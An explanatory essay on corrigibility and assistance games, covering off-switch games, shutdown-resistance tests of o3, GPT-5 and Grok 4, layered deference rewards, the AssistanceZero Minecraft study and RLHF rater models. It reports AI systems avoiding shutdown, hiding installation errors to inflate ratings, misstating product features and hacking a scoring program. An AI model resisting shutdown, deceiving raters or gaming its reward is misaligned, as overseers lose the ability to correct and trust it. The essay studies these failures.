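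Carey describes an error that the test cannot detect. Suppose a person repeatedly orders a good action, but the robot's program treats that action and a bad one as the same. The robot registers the same order every time, so it predicts the orders perfectly. It passes because the test detects errors through orders the robot didn't predict. The robot then starts acting on its own and always performs the bad action. If the good action was shutting down, the robot will never obey a shutdown order, even though its records show a perfect model.

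### More rounds, human mistakes and the cost of asking

The off-switch result changes even without a programming error. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* extends the game to 100 rounds with two possible actions, one worth −1 each time and the other worth 1. The robot proposes the bad action first, and the person tells it to shut down. In a one-round game the robot would comply, but here it has 99 rounds left in which the other action might be useful. If the robot thinks that action is equally likely to be worth 1 or −1, ignoring the order and proposing it next is worth 49.5 on average, while shutting down is worth 0.

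The post fixes this by letting the person answer "wait", which rejects the proposal but leaves the robot on. Someone who knows of a better action will say "wait", so an order to shut down means that nothing else is worth doing, and a robot that interprets the order this way has no reason to stay on.

The repair works less well when people make mistakes. Suppose the robot thinks that people say "shut down" by mistake 10% of the time when the other action is good, and always say it when that action is bad. After an order to shut down, the other action still has a 9% chance of being good. Staying on to propose it is worth about 9 over the remaining rounds, as long as the person answers the next question correctly. The robot therefore has an incentive to ignore the order, even though its model of the person may be exactly right.

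Mistakes are also more likely when the robot asks for approval of a long plan with many branches. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* suggests having people approve only plans in which the robot asks again before each small, simple step. A commenter on the post doubts that people can always judge whether a small step is safe. For example, if a capable AI asks permission to send individual bits over the internet, a person can inspect every bit without understanding what the message will do.

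Frequent questions also burden the user. A household robot that asked whether to shut down before picking up each mug or touching each cushion would be safe but nearly useless. When this burden is taken into account, the best robot sometimes acts without asking. In the earlier hotel example, asking Alice was worth 8 more than booking at once when Rob was quite unsure what she wanted, but only 0.5 more when he was fairly confident. If interrupting her reduces the value of asking by 1, Rob should ask only in the first case.

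*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* describes the way these robots fail as somewhat reassuring. They typically pause, wait for more information or propose something else, and are unlikely to carry out an action the person has just rejected. The post suggests treating corrigibility as a matter of degree. The commenter replies that human irrationality is mostly harmless if the robot knows exactly what form it takes, and that the serious failures come from a wrong human model or prior. In that case, a robot might do more than pause. An assistance game lets people correct the robot's beliefs about its objective, but not the rule it uses to form those beliefs.

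### Ranking shutdown above the task

Designers can make deference a goal in its own right instead of deriving it from uncertainty. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) notes that the off-switch result requires an AI that already tries to serve a person's objective, and that building one is a difficult open problem. It proposes a way for designers to add deference to any goal.

The simplest way to rank shutdown above a model's task is to instruct the model to allow it. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen AI models a series of math problems and warned them partway through that requesting the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. A prompt telling them to allow shutdown reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown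 took priority over every other instruction reduced its rate to 2%. In a later test, researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated the resistance in three models by explaining to them how to shut themselves down. These tests show that a clear ranking can work in simple cases, but none of the tasks involved serious harm, so they don't show that it would hold when more was at stake.

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, builds the ranking into the AI's reward. The reward has five parts, in order of priority:

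1. Deference: wait for a person's approval before acting.
2. Switch access: keep the off switch working.
3. Truthfulness: make only true statements.
4. Caution: avoid actions that permanently remove future options.
5. The task itself, with a reward between −B and B.

The AI maximizes a weighted sum of the five. The weights α₁ to α₅ decrease down the list, and the gaps between them must be large enough that no gain lower down can pay for a violation higher up. For deference, the condition is

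2α₁ > 2α₃ + α₄ + 2Bα₅

Suppose B is 10 and the weights are 73, 50, 42, 41 and 1. Acting without approval changes the first part from 73 to −73, a loss of 146. The AI could gain at most 84 + 41 + 20 = 145 in truthfulness, caution and the task combined, so it waits, however good it thinks the action is and however unreliable it thinks the person is. In Carey's game, a sign error in the task reward could not outweigh a large enough reward for deference.

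Nayebi proves that in a single round, the best policy under these conditions always waits, keeps the switch working and tells the truth. If the AI has to learn the five parts from data, the probability of a violation is at most a constant times the total error in its rewards and planning. With the weights above and a reversibility penalty of at least 0.5, the constant is about 3, so a total error of 0.01 means a violation probability of at most about 3%.

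The guarantee for many rounds is much weaker than it looks. It requires the margin protecting each safety goal to be larger than the most the AI could gain in all later rounds, including from the other safety rewards. The margin for caution is at most α₄, while the weights required by the theorem make the possible later gains more than 9α₄ × γ / (1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. Both conditions can hold only if γ is below 0.1, so the AI must value a reward in the next round at less than a tenth of the same reward now. An assistant that plans a long project needs a much higher discount factor. The upper bound on the probability of a violation also grows more than tenfold with each added round, so it soon exceeds 100% unless the errors are tiny.

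Nayebi also proves that no general method can decide whether an arbitrary AI, such as one that an attacker has modified, will ever violate these rules. Checking a limited number of the AI's steps is feasible.

The ranking removes the human model from the decision to defer, but people still have to make good decisions when the AI asks. Nayebi shows that an AI can be corrigible and still leave people worse off on average. The proof that people benefit assumes they switch the AI off whenever their evidence suggests that its action would do more harm than shutdown. It also leaves out the time they spend answering. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* calls the performance lost to such designs a "safety tax".

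## Assistance games built with learned or weaker human models

The first assistance games that researchers solved had only a handful of possible goals, such as a few recipes. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, built one with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals and tested the resulting assistant with real people. In their game, a simplified version of the block-building video game Minecraft, a person has a plan for a house, and an assistant that can't see the plan helps to build it.

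### Helping to build an unknown house

The building site is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions, each empty or holding one of nine types of block. At each step, the person and the assistant can each move, place a block, break a block or do nothing. Both gain a point for a change that brings the site closer to the plan and lose a point for one that takes it further away. The plans come from an earlier study whose participants built any house they liked.

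An assistant trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, built almost nothing. Because it didn't know the plan, it lost points for most of its early guesses and learned to stop guessing. Laidlaw and colleagues got the assistant to build 7% of the house by rewarding it only for its own blocks and adding a bonus for correct ones. They warn that this is no longer an assistance game and could be dangerous, because the assistant might prevent the person from placing blocks so it can place them itself.

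Their own method, AssistanceZero, separates working out the plan from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, a program that plays Go and chess by simulating possible moves. AlphaZero knows the rules and the goal of its game, but the assistant knows neither the plan nor what the person will do next. A neural network therefore predicts both from the history of the game. The assistant uses these predictions to look ahead:

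1. It picks an action that looks promising or that it has rarely tried.
2. It draws a human action from the predicted probabilities and works out what the site would then look like.
3. It estimates the reward by averaging over its beliefs about the plan.
4. It continues from the new site until it reaches a situation it hasn't examined, where the network estimates the reward still to come.

Suppose the network gives a 70% probability that stone belongs in an empty position. Placing stone there is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points on average. If the probability is only 40%, the same action is worth −0.2 points, so the assistant does better by waiting until the person's actions reveal more.

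In the first tests, a simulated person working alone completed 71% of the plan with 200 building actions. With AssistanceZero, the person and the assistant together completed 80%, and the person needed only 158 actions. The assistant built 27% of the house.

### Eight models of a Minecraft player

The assistant learns by playing with a simulated person, so it can pick up false ideas about real people. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight human models of three kinds:

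- Two learned to build the plan by maximizing reward. One of them included some randomness, which approximates the Boltzmann model.
- Three learned to imitate recordings of five people, who built 18 houses between them. In half of the recordings, an experienced player helped without seeing the plan.
- Three combined imitation with a search for rewarding actions.

The table compares four of these models with real people building alone. A model's prediction error is lower when it gives a higher probability to what people did.

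| Human model | Prediction error | House completed after 5 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximately Boltzmann-rational | 12.2 | 96% | 100% |
| Reward-maximizing, based on AlphaZero | 6.9 | 97% | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.9 | 17% | 71% |
| Imitation with search | 2.0 | 44% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 42% | 95% |

If the errors use natural logarithms, as is usual, the last of these models typically gave a person's next action a probability of about 14%, compared with about 1 in 200,000 for the approximately Boltzmann-rational model. The pure imitation model predicted single actions best but built too slowly, probably because small mistakes accumulated.

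The researchers then trained an assistant with each human model and tested it with all eight. The assistants trained with the combined models did best, and those trained with the two reward-maximizing models did worst. The result supports the critics' claim that the human model matters, but it also supports Russell's view that machines can learn such models, since 18 recordings were enough to make a useful one in this task.

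The designers still had to decide how strongly the combined model should favor high-reward actions over imitated ones. Like β, this setting determines how competent the simulated person is. With the three values they tried, the simulated person completed 60%, 44% or 36% of the house in five minutes. They chose the middle value, which came closest to real people's pace and still predicted their actions well.

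This comparison was possible because the participants built from plans they had been given. Every recording therefore came with the correct goal, so the theorem that any goal fits any behavior was not an obstacle. Without the plans, it would be unclear whether someone who had built little after five minutes was slow or just wanted a small house.

The formal version of the game also assumes that the person's actions depend only on the site and the plan. A person who teaches, like the one Lazarski and Fisac's pragmatic robot is designed for, also considers what the assistant already believes. In practice, the imitation models predicted people's actions better when given the history of the game.

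### What the study with people tested

Sixteen people took part in the final study. Each practiced building one house and then built it four more times in random order: alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained to imitate the experienced helper, and with a human expert. On a five-point scale, they rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1, the imitating assistant's at 1.7 and the human expert's at 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants were impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. When someone broke one or two misplaced blocks, it removed others like them.

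Success here means finishing the house with less human effort, and predicting people's actions is not enough for that. Laidlaw and colleagues also tested an assistant that predicts the person's next action and acts only when it is confident, like a code-completion program. With a simulated person, it built 2.3% of the house. AssistanceZero, which had to infer the plan to help, built 26% and reduced the person's building actions from 245 to 179.

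However, the researchers gave the participants a blueprint to follow. The participants didn't have to work out what they wanted, and any block that differed from the blueprint counted as a mistake. People who design their own houses may change their minds or prefer the assistant's version, and an uneven wall may be deliberate. The study shows that an assistant can infer an assigned goal from imperfect behavior, but it doesn't test whether the assistant can tell an unusual preference from an error.

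### The human model inside RLHF

Laidlaw and colleagues hope that assistance games will eventually replace reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train chatbots. In RLHF, people choose which of two answers they prefer. Developers train a *reward model* to predict these choices, then train the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

The Minecraft experiments did not include RLHF. Raters would have had to compare single actions, and it is hard to judge whether an assistant should have moved left or up. The results therefore show that an assistance game can do better than imitation, but not that it can do better than RLHF.

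RLHF may seem to avoid the problem of choosing a human model, but it has one too. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, give the usual formula for the probability that a rater prefers A to B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(G(A) − G(B))))

G is the total reward of an answer or a sequence of actions. This formula is the Boltzmann model for a person with two actions, choosing A and choosing B. If β is 1 and G is 2 higher for A than for B, raters choose A 88% of the time under this model.

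Training uses the formula in reverse. If raters choose A 88% of the time, the reward model learns that A is worth 2 more, even if they choose A only because it sounds more confident. If the formula is right, enough comparisons determine every value of G up to a constant that doesn't affect behavior. Lang and colleagues therefore describe RLHF as a special case of assistance in which people's only actions are statements of preference.

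### Raters who see only part of the work

The formula assumes that raters know what they are rating. An AI agent that installs software or searches the web does much of its work where raters can't see it, so they must guess some of what happened. Lang and colleagues add the rater's beliefs to the formula, replacing G with the value the rater expects given what the rater saw.

In one example, an agent installs software and can hide error messages. Suppose a failed installation is worth −5 and leaving the computer alone is worth 0. A rater who sees no error message thinks there is a 10% chance that the agent hid a failure, so they value what they see at −0.5. If β is 1, they prefer a failure with a hidden error to one with a visible error about 99% of the time, although both are worth −5. Standard RLHF therefore assigns a higher reward to hiding errors.

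Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*. They also define *overjustification*, in which an AI gives up real value to make its good work more visible, for instance by filling the screen with detailed logs. They prove that if what happened fully determines what raters see, an AI that maximizes apparent value either does as well as possible in reality or shows at least one of these faults.

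Raters may also have to judge advice before they know how it turns out. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained shopping chatbots in two ways. One learned from ratings given at the end of the conversation. The other learned from ratings given after a simulation had shown what the customer bought and whether it met their needs. A language model supplied the ratings for training, but 200 people then tested the chatbots:

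| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Customers' rating after the conversation (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Their rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The true value is −1 for an unsuitable product and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, it is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. In one conversation, the first chatbot falsely said that two products had the 8K resolution a customer needed, while the second said that none did.

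People liked both chatbots about equally at first, so their immediate ratings didn't reveal the problem. The second method works because the chatbot can't improve the simulated outcome by describing a product too favorably. The method still relies on a simulation of what customers do and what happens next. As in the Minecraft study, the researchers told people what they needed.

Another approach is to model what raters believe. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, use the example of raters who watched videos of a simulated robot hand and approved when they thought it was holding a ball, though sometimes it was only in front of the ball. Suppose raters are 90% sure the hand is holding the ball and give a rating of 9. Standard RLHF learns that a hand in front of a ball is worth 9. A system with an accurate model of the raters' beliefs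 can instead infer that holding the ball is worth 9 / 0.9 = 10.

Nobody can describe raters' beliefs exactly, so Lang and Forré look for a weaker requirement. They assume that people judge behavior by adding up the values of its features. The system can use different features, as long as a linear formula translates them into the rater's features and gives the rater's beliefs for everything the rater sees. They suggest building such a system from a large pretrained model but haven't tested this. If its features leave out something that raters notice, the translation fails.

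*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) shows that even perfect ratings during training may not be enough to make an AI report its own beliefs. Its example is an AI that learns from an engineer's verdicts to judge whether code is correct. If all the verdicts in training are right, an AI that reports its own beliefs and one that predicts the engineer's verdicts score equally well. They differ later, when the code contains an error too subtle for the engineer to notice. Training that only rewards good performance could produce either AI.

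The result is stronger if the engineer's mistakes in training follow a pattern the AI can learn. Every AI that performs optimally in all conditions then predicts the engineer's verdicts instead of reporting what it believes, and a more accurate model of the engineer improves those predictions. The theorems cover only training based on an AI's behavior, so methods that examine its internal workings might still favor an honest AI.

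### An assistance game for chatbots

Laidlaw and colleagues outline a chatbot version of their game. The user and the chatbot act by sending messages, and θ is a written task description that only the user knows. One language model plays the user, perhaps after further training on real conversations. When the conversation ends, another model uses the description to judge whether the chatbot completed the task. For a coding assistant, θ could be a set of tests for the finished program, including some that the user doesn't see.

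A chatbot trained this way would have a reason to ask about an unclear request, because its reward depends on the whole conversation. It would also gain less by fooling the user, because the judge knows the task. Laidlaw and colleagues present this as future work and haven't tested it.

This proposal involves all the same design choices as the kitchen example. The collection of tasks is the list of possible objectives, and the model that plays the user is the human model. If the simulated user's requests are clearer than those of real people, the chatbot may learn to take real people too literally. The judge also has to be hard to fool, because a chatbot could learn to exploit its weaknesses, as OpenAI's o3 did with its scoring program. Hidden tests would catch mistakes that the user misses, but only if someone has written a test for them.

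A shared reward doesn't guarantee that the user stays well informed, either. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) studies games in which the players see only part of what happens, and notes that an assistant sometimes has to choose between informing the user and improving the outcome in other ways.

### Using several human models

Some designs are meant to depend less on any single human model. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) uses three simulated raters. One is accurate, one consistently finds traps somewhat appealing, and one rates traps erratically. The AI measures how much their ratings differ and discounts the rewards they disagree on.

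This works only if the raters make different mistakes. Ratings of 1, 5 and 9 have an average of 5 and a standard deviation of about 3.3, so the AI becomes cautious. If all three raters are fooled in the same way and give a 5, the average is the same but the standard deviation is zero, so the AI does not become cautious.

*Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) proves that adding more raters can't correct an error they all share. For example, an AI might choose between two options 10,000 times. Raters should prefer one option to a standard alternative 51% of the time and the other 50% of the time, but every rater prefers each option 50% of the time. The AI can't tell which option is better, so it chooses the worse one about half the time. Each wrong choice adds a loss of 0.01, so the expected total loss is 50, however many raters there are.

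Designers can also assume less about a single person. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* assumes only that the person's average loss approaches zero over time. For example, a total loss of at most √T after T choices means an average of at most 0.1 after 100 choices and 0.01 after 10,000. This permits many kinds of early mistakes but rules out a bias that the person never overcomes. If Alice always put off her papers, her robot would still misread her preferences.

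### Options that people cannot rank

The models so far assume that people can compare any two options. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) drops this assumption. Benavoli and colleagues note that RLHF usually forces raters to choose, even when neither answer seems better overall. Someone who can't rank two answers may choose one today and the other tomorrow. Benavoli and colleagues prove that such a person looks irrational to a robot that assumes complete preferences.

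Suppose answer A is accurate but blunt, answer B is kind but vague, and answer C is the same as A with one error corrected. Raters are split evenly between A and B and between C and B, but 88% prefer C to A. With β = 1, the RLHF formula requires

G(A) = G(B), G(C) = G(B) and G(C) = G(A) + 2

No three numbers satisfy all of these equations, so the reward model must get at least one comparison wrong. A model with separate scores for accuracy and kindness can fit the choices. C is more accurate than A and just as kind, but neither A nor C beats B on both. The robot can then leave the choice to the person instead of inventing a ranking.

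The robot still has to assume that when people have preferences, their choices reveal them. A rater who would prefer A to B after careful thought, but finds the comparison too difficult, might make the same choices as a rater who has no preference between them.

### Helping without inferring a goal

An assistant can also help without deciding what the person wants. A kitchen robot that doesn't know whether someone wants coffee or tea can boil water, which both drinks need, so that the person can make either one sooner. Researchers call a person's ability to affect what happens *empowerment*, and measure it by how much information the person's actions carry about the future. Two equally likely actions give the person one bit of empowerment if they lead to different outcomes, and none if they lead to the same outcome.

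Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, used this idea to train an assistant that suggests code while a programmer types. The aim is for it to write the obvious parts and leave the decisions to the programmer. They prepared the training examples in three steps:

1. Cut a finished program at a random point.
2. Have a language model estimate how probable the text after the cut is, one piece at a time.
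3. Keep the longest stretch whose total probability stays above a threshold, and train the assistant to suggest that stretch and then stop.

Suppose the next four pieces of text have probabilities of 98%, 97%, 95% and 50%. The first three together have a probability of about 90%, and all four have about 45%. With a threshold of 80%, the assistant learns to suggest three pieces and let the programmer choose the fourth.

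Eighteen programmers compared this assistant with an untrained model limited to short suggestions, without knowing which was which. Fourteen (78%) said they would enjoy using this assistant more. It made about 208 suggestions per person, compared with 333 for the untrained model, and people accepted 8.1% of them, compared with 6.2%. They also deleted less of the code they had accepted. A simulated programmer wrote more correct programs with the assistant, but the reported results don't include whether people did.

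This method still uses a human model, but a weaker one. An assistance game needs P(action | θ), but the coding assistant needs only P(action), the probability of what the programmer will type next. The assistant can learn this from behavior alone, so the designer doesn't have to specify which actions are mistakes.

The designer has to assume that people benefit from having more influence over what happens. The method also measures that influence only roughly, by treating unpredictable text as important. For example, a variable's name may be hard to predict but make no difference to what the program does.

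An assistant that writes only what people would probably have written anyway can do little to correct them. If a programmer is about to make a common mistake, the assistant may make it for them. Christiano saw this limit in mimicry. The Minecraft assistant that acted only on confident predictions worked on a similar principle and built very little.
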